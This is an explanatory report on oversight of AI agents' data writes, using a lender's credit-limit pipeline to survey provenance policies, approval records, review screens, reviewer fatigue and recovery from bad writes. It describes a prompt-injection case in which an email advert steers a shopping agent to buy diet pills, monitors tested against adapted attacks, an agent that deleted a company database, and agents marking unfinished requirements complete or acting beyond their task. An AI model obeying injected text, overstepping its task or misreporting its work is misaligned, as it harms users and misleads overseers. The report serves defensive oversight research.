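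{*o* : *B*(*M*(*o*)) is true} ∪ {*F*(*o*) : *B*(*M*(*o*)) is false, unless *F* removes the row}

A policy can have five clauses.

| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| SOURCE | Names the tables a query must read for the policy to apply. With the word REQUIRED, any write to the sink fails unless it draws on that table |
| SINK | Limits the policy to queries that write to a named table |
| DIMENSION | Names other tables that the constraint can consult, such as a list of staff roles |
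| CONSTRAINT | Gives the test that each result row must pass |
| ON FAIL | Drops the row (REMOVE), cancels the query (KILL) or runs a function the user has written |

If several policies apply to a query, each row has to satisfy all of them. When a row fails more than one, cancelling the query takes priority over dropping the row, and dropping it takes priority over changing it.

### A policy for the lender's review queue

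The simple rule that every income behind a credit limit must be reviewed would hold back many harmless changes. The following policy also lets a limit through if it rises only slightly:

```
SOURCE Customers SINK CreditLimits
DIMENSION ApprovedLimits A
CONSTRAINT min(Customers.reviewed) = 1 OR
  (CreditLimits.account = A.account AND
   CreditLimits.amount <= A.amount + 600)
ON FAIL hold_for_review
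```

The $600 comes from the expected-loss formula. With a 2% error rate, a 70% catch rate and a $2 review, checking a write is worthwhile if an error would cost the lender more than $143. The lender loses a little under a quarter of any credit it grants by mistake, so a $143 loss corresponds to a rise of about $614.

`ApprovedLimits` contains the last limit that a person approved for each account. If the policy compared the new limit with last night's instead, an agent that repeated an error could raise the limit by $600 every night without review. For account A, the new limit is $20,000, the approved limit is $11,400, and one income is unreviewed. The row fails both tests, so `hold_for_review` adds it to the reviewers' queue and returns $11,400 instead. A wrong reduction would pass this policy, so the lender would need another test for large reductions.

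Summers and Wu built the policy language, the software that enforces it, and the REMOVE and KILL responses. Their design also accepts functions that users write, for example to send violations to a dashboard. The lender would have to write `hold_for_review` and build the queue. The function would have to add the row to the queue and return immediately, because the query can't finish until the function returns.

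A version that lets a person decide on each violation while the query continues is less developed. Summers and Wu say they have implemented it, but they leave describing and testing it to later work. In their earlier paper, Summers and colleagues only propose holding individual rows for a person to verify partway through a query, which would require new components inside the database engine.

### Check the policy without storing provenance

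The obvious way to enforce such a policy is to record the full provenance of every result and then search it for violations, but recording it can slow a query enormously. Summers and Wu's software, Passant, rewrites the query so that the database checks the policy as it goes. For a policy that requires only reviewed incomes and drops any row that fails, the lender's simplified job would become

```
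SELECT account, amount FROM (
  SELECT h.account,
         least(2 * sum(c.income), 20000) AS amount,
         min(c.reviewed) AS all_reviewed
  FROM Customers c JOIN Holders h ON c.id = h.customer
  GROUP BY h.account) AS limits
WHERE all_reviewed = 1
```

Passant added the `min` line and the final filter. The database already visits every holder's row to add up the incomes, so it can find the lowest `reviewed` value on the same pass, without building a list of monomials. This works for sums, counts, minimums and other results that a database can build up piece by piece. For other calculations, Passant uses a slower method that does require provenance.

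Summers and Wu tested the method on every monotonic query in the TPC-H benchmark, where extra source rows can only add results. On a 10 GB database in DuckDB, the method added less than 10% to the running time of all but one query. They also compared DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server on a 1 GB database. On average across the engines, the rewritten queries were no slower than the originals. In one example from DAPLab, a query that took 100 milliseconds took 100.11 with a policy.

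Summers and Wu had every row pass its policy in these speed tests because they expected that to be the slowest case. The results therefore don't include the time a function like `hold_for_review` would take, although the lender would call it for only a few dozen accounts a night.

Asking a language model to check the policy is slower and less reliable. DAPLab asked two models whether a tax agent's queries broke the rule that only 50% of a meal is deductible. Half the queries did. The models took seconds per query, and the best accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 50% by rejecting every query. In a different test, Summers and Wu asked GPT-5.2 whether each of 1,000 updates followed a fixed order of steps. It got them all right but took about 100 times as long as Passant. A model may do well when the prompt contains everything the rule depends on, but the tax rule depended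 on which receipts each expense came from.

The method covers only monotonic queries, so it can't handle a job that raises the limit of every account with no missed payments.

It also checks one query at a time. Suppose the job copies incomes into a temporary table and then calculates limits from the copy. The second query doesn't read `Customers`, so the policy doesn't apply. The lender could copy the `reviewed` column too and write a policy for the temporary table, but somebody would have to know that the table exists. DAPLab lists enforcement across several steps as future work.

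### Extend the policy to an agent's actions

An agent does much of its work through tools that don't involve SQL. *Environment Steering* applies the same kind of policy to these tools by treating the agent's run as a database. Each tool has one table for its inputs and another for its outputs. When the agent calls a tool, the software treats the call as a new row in the input table and checks the policies before running the tool.

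In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. While searching her email for the verification code needed at checkout, the agent reads an advertisement containing an instruction to buy diet pills and tries to buy them. The purchase is valid in form, but the product number came from an email, and the policy requires it to come from the matching row of her order history.

The software blocks the call and sends the agent a message with the rule it broke and the source the value should come from. The agent must then rewrite the call as an SQL query that takes the value from a named table. At the lender, this would help with tracing as well as safety, because the query would record which document supplied the income and the tracker wouldn't have to count all 40 documents in the agent's context as sources.

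Explaining a violation to the agent helps it complete its tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks, attacks almost never succeeded under any version of the policies. Compared with no defence, stopping the agent at its first violation cut task completion by 36.2 points and a generic warning cut it by 10.5, while a specific explanation raised it by 6.5. Across four benchmarks and five models, the method reduced the average success rate of attacks from between 30% and 74% to between 0.2% and 14%.

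A language model wrote most of the policies for each task, and people checked them. Some policies were too strict and blocked safe actions. The benchmarks also mostly test single tool calls, so the results provide little evidence about harm that builds up over several steps or inside a tool.

A retry takes less effort than a review, so the lender could let the agent try again before calling a person. But if a policy requires the new income to appear in the call transcript, the agent might satisfy it by choosing another number that the customer mentioned. One retry would be a sensible limit, after which a reviewer sees both attempts. Writes on the fixed list should go to a person even if the retry passes.

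### Hold the write, branch the data or review it later

Once the rule has flagged a write, the lender can hold it until someone approves it. This is the safest choice when other systems read the data immediately, but the customer has to wait. If the lender commits the write first and reviews it later, nobody waits, but an error can do damage before the review.

Suppose the lender starts making instant loan offers, and a quarter of the $2,000 loss happens before a reviewer checks a wrong income. Holding the write prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $500 × 0.7 = $7. If the delay costs $1 in calls from impatient customers, the lender should hold the write. If only the nightly job reads incomes, committing the write immediately and reviewing it by evening gives the same protection without the delay. That is true only if the graph contains every program that reads incomes during the day.

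A branch suits a task with several connected changes because a person can approve or reject them together. The lender can also run the nightly job on the branch and show the reviewer the credit limits that would result.

A branch has to include everything the agent's work depends on. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that explores alternative database designs from a Python program. If only the database branches, the program keeps outdated information about the database's structure. If only the program branches, the agent's experiments change the real database. Their tool, Chkpt, can save the state of a whole computing environment. It took 1.46 seconds to save 1 GB of memory and files, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool.

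Discarding a branch can't undo an email or a bank transfer. The lender would have to give the agent a simulated mail system, or hold the messages until someone approves the branch. An approval can also go out of date if, for example, a customer makes a payment while her branch waits overnight for approval.

### Tie the approval to one exact change

A person's approval is useful only if the system then makes the change that the person approved. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose storing each approval as a record that software must check before it acts. The agent doesn't hold the password or key needed for the action. A separate program, the adapter, holds it and acts only if four conditions are true:

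1. The workflow passed through the approval step that its plan required.
2. The reviewer decided under the policy version and the log of past decisions that the system fixed at the start.
3. The content is identical to what the reviewer approved.
4. Any reused or automatic approval has passed its own checks.

Suppose the lender holds an income figure of $32,000 for review and the reviewer corrects it to $3,200. The approval record contains fingerprints of the agent's proposal, the correction and the result, along with the evidence on the reviewer's screen. If anyone changes the figure afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches and the adapter does not write it.

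The design doesn't lock the customer's row while the reviewer is thinking. The lender can cover that gap with an ordinary database technique, which is to make the write depend on the version the reviewer saw:

```
UPDATE Customers SET monthly_income = 3200, version = 17
WHERE id = 48213 AND version = 16
```

If another program has changed the row in the meantime, version 16 is no longer current and the update changes nothing. The lender then has to ask for a new approval.

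Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether reusing old approvals could save work. They replayed 271,035 public records of human decisions and reused a past decision whenever a new case exactly matched the earlier one on a few chosen features.

| Type of decision | Reviews avoided | Cases where reuse disagreed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes by agents | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Wikipedia translations | 16.8% | 5.3% |
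| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, since two writers can reasonably treat the same suggestion differently. The results are more worrying for an automatic rule that approved short, low-risk translations if they passed checks on length, terminology and structure. In about 63% of the extra cases it let through, the person had made a different decision. Many of those people had smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, which the checks didn't cover.

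The lender would gain little by reusing approvals of income changes, because reuse would be safe only for the same customer, transcript and row version. If the lender approves small changes automatically, as the $600 allowance permits, people should still check a random sample of them.

This evidence comes from replayed records, not from a working approval system. The design also depends on the agent having no other way to act. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents can often reach their user's own credentials, and leave that problem to whoever deploys the system. An agent with that kind of access deleted PocketOS's database, and an approval record would have prevented this only if the hosting company had refused every request that didn't come through the adapter.

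## Show the reviewer how the write leads to its consequence

Sending a wrong income to a reviewer prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects it. The lender estimated that each review of an income change gains $28, assuming that reviewers catch 70% of errors. If they caught only 5%, a review would gain $2, which is what it costs. The share they catch depends on how tired they are, how rarely they see an error, and what the screen shows them.

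### A prompt that shows only the next step

A prompt can mislead even a careful reader. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the request to send `report.csv` to the auditor gives the user no reason to refuse, because it doesn't show that the agent copied the forbidden rows into that file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

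The lender has the same problem. A prompt to set customer 48213's monthly income to 32000 shows the reviewer a valid field and a possible figure, since some people earn that much. It doesn't show that the customer said $3,200, that her old income was $2,900, or that her credit limit would rise by $8,600.

Most approval prompts in live products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

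### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger for cases like the invoices. It combines an approval screen with the monitor that supplies the screen's evidence. A recorder logs each call the agent makes, with its actual arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's description of the call. A tracker then builds a lineage graph in which each edge shows that one item came from another, that the agent copied an item somewhere, or that the agent gave someone access.

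Because the tracker follows the safe rule, `report.csv` keeps its link to the raw invoice rows whatever the agent calls it. Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, the monitor combines the action with this history, checks the result against the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It also records which events and which parts of the restriction led to each verdict.

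The screen shows the reviewer the evidence without giving a verdict. The user's restriction appears word for word at the top, followed by the history of the file and the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the approval buttons, the reviewer reads a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement, and the screen marks any missing evidence. If the arguments change after the review, the software has to check again, much as Guarded Commits ties an approval to one exact change.

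### Do people make better decisions with it?

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
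| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them tests only how the facts were arranged. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher), so the ledger may not have reduced unsafe approvals.

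The evidence for showing more facts is stronger. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the full log than with the short description, nearly three times the raw difference between the log and the ledger. The lender should first make sure its screen includes the source and history of each write, then decide how to arrange them.

The ledger brought no improvement for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. These numbers are small, but the result matters for the lender, whose path from a customer's income to a collection letter has five edges. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

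Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a real reviewer would see. If 2% of the lender's 40 flagged writes are wrong, a reviewer with the ledger group's error rates would reject about 0.6 wrong writes a day and 5.6 correct ones, so nine out of ten rejections would be mistakes. In practice, a reviewer who rarely saw an error would probably reject less often, which would block fewer correct writes but let more wrong ones through.

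### Does the monitor find the right evidence?

The volunteers saw only correct statements about what each action would do, but in a real system the monitor has to work these out. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, it detected 89.2% of violations (95.0% of the local ones and 86.2% of the cumulative ones). Of the other 13 violations, it returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions.

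They then removed parts of the monitor and made its task harder. The last column shows how many unsafe actions the agent carried out in 120 attacks when software blocked both "violation" and "unknown".

| Version of the test | Cumulative violations detected | False alarms, out of 120 | Unsafe actions, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 86.2% | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage edges | 60.0% | 6 | 18 |
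| No accumulated history | 20.0% | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 37.5% | 15 | 27 |
| Attacks adapted to avoid the monitor | 75.0% | 5 | 12 |
| Some events missing from the record | 63.8% | 8 | 8 |

Removing the lineage edges tripled the number of unsafe actions, which is direct evidence that lineage can improve oversight. But lineage isn't enough by itself. In the fourth row, where the monitor didn't have the user's restriction, it detected fewer violations and raised three times as many false alarms. The lender has no such restriction, so its list of consequential records has to provide the standard instead.

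When events were missing, the monitor detected far fewer violations, but unsafe actions rose only from six to eight because the software also blocked unknown cases. This blocking also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed, from 100 of 120 with a complete record to 92. A lender with an unrecorded spreadsheet would face the same choice between blocking legitimate work and allowing more unsafe actions, on a larger scale.

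The agents ran on two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters. The 120 violations came from 24 attacks, each scripted in five versions, so they are not independent cases. A stronger agent might reach a forbidden result by routes the scripts don't include.

### Why a clear screen can mislead

A screen that makes evidence easier to read can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, although the screen listed the agent's steps.

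The second study compared shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, people who saw a flowchart of its steps recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of that gap may be due to differences in task difficulty. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

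A lineage graph can be accurate even when the data passing through it is wrong. The lender could correctly draw arrows from the call transcript to the customer table, then to the nightly job and the credit limit, and the income would still be ten times too high. A reviewer needs to see the values at each step as well as the arrows.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the original display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. Among people who missed an error, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect rows of green check marks contributed, because the agent could mark a requirement as complete when it wasn't.

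Programmers show the same false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty programs that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who frequently delegated work to AI agents did no better than others.

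The lender therefore shouldn't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals need a second check. The time a reviewer spends may be a more useful sign. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference is the time needed for the repair. If a reviewer who normally takes two minutes approves an income in five seconds, a colleague could look at it again.

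### Rare errors wear down attention

People miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because most students tended to make the same mistake.

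At the lender, only about 2% of the flagged writes are wrong, or roughly four in a five-day week. Adding reviewers and following the majority might not help. Holding a write whenever either of two reviewers objects would catch more errors but would also delay more correct writes.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that approval becomes a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from fatigue or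 pressure to finish.

Anthropic tested this directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding task and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate was lower than any in Turan's simulation, where reviewers catch every error at first and never fall below 20%.

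The company used these results to justify replacing prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. A lender's reviewers should do better because checking writes is their whole job, but the 13.6% result is still a good reason to measure their catch rate instead of assuming it is 70%.

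A classifier of this kind wouldn't solve the lender's problem. In the design Anthropic first described, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results. It can recognise a command that deletes a database, but if the lender's agent gets the call transcript from a tool, the classifier can't compare the $32,000 with what the customer said. Anthropic also notes that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

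A recent failure can restore attention, though perhaps only briefly. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Feedback may also help. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase.

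The lender could provide such reminders by adding test cases with known answers. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Of the ordinary images, 20% showed cancerous cells, and a third of all images were test cases with feedback. When the researchers raised the cancerous share of the test cases from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

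If the lender added ten test cases a day, five of them wrong, about 12% of the writes on the reviewer's screen would contain an error instead of 2%. The tests would take the reviewer 20 minutes a day. After 20 working days, the reviewer would have judged 100 wrong test cases, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about nine percentage points. The lender would have to keep the test cases out of the real customer table, and adding many more of them could tire the reviewer enough to cancel the benefit.

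### A review screen for the lender

The table drafts a screen for the wrong income, using the simplified credit-limit job.

| Part of the screen | Text the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Source | The customer's words in call 90417: "I make thirty-two hundred a month now." Links to the recording and the full transcript |
| Change | Monthly income of customer 48213: $2,900 before, $32,000 after |
| Consequence | If you approve, tonight's job will raise account A's credit limit from $11,400 to $20,000 |
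| Path | Customer's income: $2,900 to $32,000. Account's combined income: $5,700 to $34,800. Credit limit: $11,400 to $20,000 |
| Gap | This income also affects the repayment score used for collection letters. The tracker has not calculated that effect |
| Undoing it | Restoring the old income before tonight's job prevents the increase. After that, the customer may borrow against the higher limit |
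| Choices | Approve $32,000, enter another income, keep $2,900, or mark "can't tell" |

The source comes first because it is the only part that reveals the error. The screen should show the transcript itself, since an agent's summary could repeat the extra zero. The other 39 documents in the agent's context can stay behind a link. If software such as Sightline chose which sources to show, the screen should label that choice as an estimate.

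The original request also helps reviewers notice when an agent has done more than someone asked. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. People who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of the actions outside the task. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 approved an airport call that the task didn't include, and 12 approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

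Another group set rules in advance, mostly choosing to decide each case when it arose. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan also found that people reported feeling in control under all the designs. If a customer called only to update her income and the lender's agent then requested a higher credit limit, the reviewer could see from the transcript that she hadn't asked for one.

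The path includes amounts because arrows alone, even correct ones, can falsely reassure the reviewer. For the collection letter, it would show the repayment score rising from, say, 40 to 91, and the letter changing from an offer of a repayment plan to a final demand. Nobody has tested whether including amounts helps with long chains, where the ledger did not help.

The screen has no green check marks and no recommendation to approve. If a search of the transcript doesn't find 32,000, the screen can show that, but it shouldn't present a match as proof that the income is right, because a customer might mention $32,000 as the price of a car.

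*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is reversible, so that people don't treat every action of the same type as equally risky. One interviewee described refusing several requests, only for the agent to try another approach. The lender's screen should therefore show any rejected attempts beside a new one.

Reviewers need a "Can't tell" button because, with only two buttons, they must guess when the recording is unclear. Choosing it should leave account A's limit at $11,400 until someone calls the customer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered a similar option in their second study and judged it a valid answer for several of the tasks.

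All of this should fit in one view. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and a live view of its actions, and they often missed actions when the screen changed quickly.

Small warnings are also easy to miss. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong when a notice appeared once at the start, compared with 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every response and 25.0% when an alert interrupted their work. The paper recommends alerts that interrupt people and are quick to check. Too many interruptions would cause the same fatigue as too many prompts, so the lender could reserve these alerts for gaps that might hide harm it can't repair.

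For a write with one clear value, the lender could go further and hide the agent's figure at first. The reviewer would listen to the customer and type the income she stated, and software would compare the two figures. A reviewer who typed $3,200 would expose the extra zero without having to suspect the agent of a mistake. Because every review would require listening to the customer, the reviewer couldn't approve out of habit, even if errors were rare. This would take longer than clicking a button, and it wouldn't work for a call summary or a merger of two customer files, which have no single figure to type.

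## Reopen the decision when a write turns out to matter later

A reviewer can judge a write only by the uses it has at the time. Suppose the lender's agent saves 2,000 call notes a day. In December, almost none of them can affect a consequential record, so they pass without review. In March, the lender launches a model that reads call notes to help set credit limits. Nobody has edited a note, but about 180,000 of them, saved over 90 days, can now affect how much people can borrow.

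If a reviewer misses the extra zero in customer 48213's income, other programs and staff may act on the figure for months before anyone notices. Few agent systems can repair this kind of damage. *Always-On Agents* found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it surveyed. The benchmarks where rollback matters most test whether an agent's action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

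### Watch for new edges

A standing forward trace stays open after the agent's write and raises an alert if a new lineage edge connects that write to a consequential record. The lender doesn't have to repeat every old trace each day to do this. It can mark each column with the consequential records that the column can reach, and keep a list of the unreviewed agent writes in each column. When a new job adds an edge from column *u* to column *v*, the tracker takes four steps:

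1. It looks up the records that *v* can reach, including *v* itself if *v* is consequential.
2. If *u* already has marks for all of them, it stops.
3. Otherwise it adds the missing marks to *u* and follows the edges backward, adding them to every column upstream that lacks them.
4. It finds the unreviewed agent writes in the newly marked columns and applies the lender's rule for calling a person.

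This search takes little computing power. As long as the graph only grows, the tracker follows each edge at most once for each consequential record, and the lender's graph has about 90,000 edges. The same search should run when someone adds a record, such as the workload dashboard, to the list.

The alert is most useful before the new job first runs, so the lender should parse the job's code in advance. The lender can then delay the job or run it without the unreviewed notes.

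The backlog is the harder problem, because reviewing 180,000 notes at two minutes each would take 6,000 hours. The lender could instead run the new model on a copy of its data, once with the agent's notes and once without. If 600 credit limits differ between the two runs and those customers have three notes each, reviewers need to read 1,800 notes, which takes 60 hours. This wouldn't work if the lender had also trained the model on the notes, because each note might then slightly affect every limit. In that case, it would make more sense to check a random sample of notes for errors before training.

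Salas's prototype, MATRIX, comes close to a standing trace. It records which policies and facts each task and each earlier verdict relied on. When a policy changes, MATRIX marks everything that relied on the old version as stale and reopens only those tasks. In one test, a privacy rule changed after an agent had completed six tasks. In each of three runs, MATRIX repeated one task, while a system without lineage repeated all six. Both systems ended up with current results, so lineage saved work but didn't make the outcome more accurate.

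In the test, both systems also received notice of the change, so the result doesn't show that MATRIX would have detected it. And MATRIX reacts when an input changes, whereas the lender's notes stayed the same and only their use changed. One feature that would carry over well is that earlier verdicts can become stale too. If a reviewer approved a credit limit based on an income that later proves wrong, the lender should reopen both the approval and the limit.

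### Find everything a bad write damaged

Once the lender knows that a write was wrong, it could restore a backup from before the error, but it would also lose every correct change since then. In 2002, the database researchers Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published a method for recovering from malicious transactions without that loss. It finds the later transactions that the bad one may have affected:

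1. Put the bad transaction in a set *D*.
2. Add every later transaction that read a value written by a member of *D*.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more transactions join.
4. Repair what the members of *D* wrote, and leave everything else alone.

The table applies the method to five of the lender's transactions.

| Transaction | Reads | Writes | In *D*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: agent records the wrong income | Old income of customer 48213 | Income of 48213: $32,000 | Yes, this is the bad transaction |
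| T2: agent corrects a phone number | Old phone number of customer 51090 | New phone number of 51090 | No |
| T3: nightly job sets account A's limit | Incomes of 48213 and 48214 | Limit of A: $20,000 | Yes, it read T1's income |
| T4: nightly job sets account B's limit | Income of 51090 | Limit of B: $20,000 | No |
| T5: payment system sends $15,000 to a car dealer | Limit and balance of A | Balance of A: $15,000 owed | Yes, it read T3's limit |

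The first pass adds T3, the second adds T5, and the third adds nothing. The lender corrects the income to $3,200 and reruns T3. The two holders earn $6,000 between them, so account A's limit becomes $12,000. Restoring the old limit of $11,400 would have ignored the customer's real raise. Rerunning T5 shows that the payment system would have refused the $15,000 payment. The lender can record the account as $3,000 over its limit, but the car dealer already has the money.

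The method depends on which version of a value each transaction read. If a clerk had corrected the income before the nightly job ran, T3 would have read the clerk's figure, and *D* would contain only T1. Databases usually log what a transaction wrote but not everything it read, so the lender has to add a record of reads. The records also have to be finer than table level. Otherwise *D* would include all five transactions, because each of the later four reads a table that an earlier member of *D* wrote to.

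Luenam and Liu's *ODAM* turned the approach into a tool for commercial databases. The tool gets its list of bad transactions from an intrusion detector. A lender has no such detector for an agent's honest mistakes, so it would usually have to start from a complaint, a missed payment or a random check.

The lender should also record why a value changed. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, separates updates, where the world has changed, from revisions, where the old record was wrong. Only a revision calls past decisions into question. If the customer gets a raise in March, her December limit was still right when it was set.

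### Rerun only what the error changed

Because *D* is based on reach, it can include many transactions that the bad write didn't influence. If the write had changed an income without changing the capped credit limit, every later transaction that read the limit would still be in *D*.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, which avoids much of this unnecessary work when it repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro periodically saves copies of the file system and logs every system call (a program's request to the operating system). Once an administrator identifies the bad action, Retro restores the files that action changed and reruns later programs whose inputs may have changed as a result. If a program's inputs turn out to be unchanged, Retro doesn't rerun it or follow that chain of effects any further.

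After an attacker changed a password, that comparison reduced what Retro had to repair from 430 processes and 274 files to one process and four files. Kim and colleagues tested ten attacks, and Retro repaired six without help. In two others, the administrator had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, somebody had to redo some work by hand. Logging slowed a website for conference papers by 35% and used 4 GB a day. Heavier workloads slowed by 89% to 127% and used 100 to 150 GB a day.

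*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to websites with a system called Warp. It keeps old versions of database rows, and it logs web requests, database queries and users' browser actions. If faulty code caused the problem, an administrator can supply the corrected version without finding the bad action, and Warp reruns the past requests that used the code. A request that gives the same result needs no further work. If a faulty script had added zeros to incomes in the lender's records, this method could find every affected customer, including those who never complained.

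Warp repaired the damage from all six attacks tested on MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. Each test had 100 users, and only four users across all six tests had to resolve a conflict. The table shows how much work some of the repairs took.

| Attack | Users | Page visits rerun | Server time for the original work | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script stored in a page | 100 | 14 of 1,007 | 179 seconds | 17 seconds |
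| Malicious script stored in a page | 5,000 | 32 of 50,007 | 8,842 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Malicious database command | 5,000 | 26 of 50,005 | 8,875 seconds | 273 seconds |
| Forged requests from users' browsers | 100 | 1,005 of 1,005 | 175 seconds | 1,645 seconds |

Selective repair is therefore fast when an error affects only a small part of the system. In the last row, the corrected code affected every page visit, and the repair took more than nine times as long as the original work. Chandra and colleagues attribute part of this to their unoptimised prototype. A lender would face the same problem if an error were in a value that feeds many others, such as a district's average income. Recording everything also cut the number of pages the server could handle by 24% to 27%.

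### Mark saved answers that may be out of date

Correcting the database doesn't correct the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated supply-chain assistant that saved yes-or-no conclusions and reused them. When the researchers corrected a source fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly. Removing the outdated conclusion raised that to 99.6%. The longer the researchers waited to correct a fact, the more conclusions the assistant had built on the error.

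Checking that a memory has a valid source won't catch this. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that the link from a memory to its source stays correct after a newer record replaces that source. A note that customer 48213 earns $2,900 a month would still link correctly to version 16 of her row after version 17 arrived.

Zhang proposes giving each saved answer, report or memory one of three marks.

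| Mark | When it applies | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | None of the recorded inputs has changed | A summary of a call whose transcript nobody has corrected |
| Possibly stale | At least one input has changed, so the answer may be wrong | A saved repayment score after a correction to the customer's income |
| Undecidable | The records needed to tell are missing | A risk summary whose sources the lender has deleted |

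The system may mark a correct answer as possibly stale, but it must never mark an answer as fresh if its inputs have changed. The list of inputs therefore has to include anything that might have affected the answer, as well as the versions of the model, prompts and tools.

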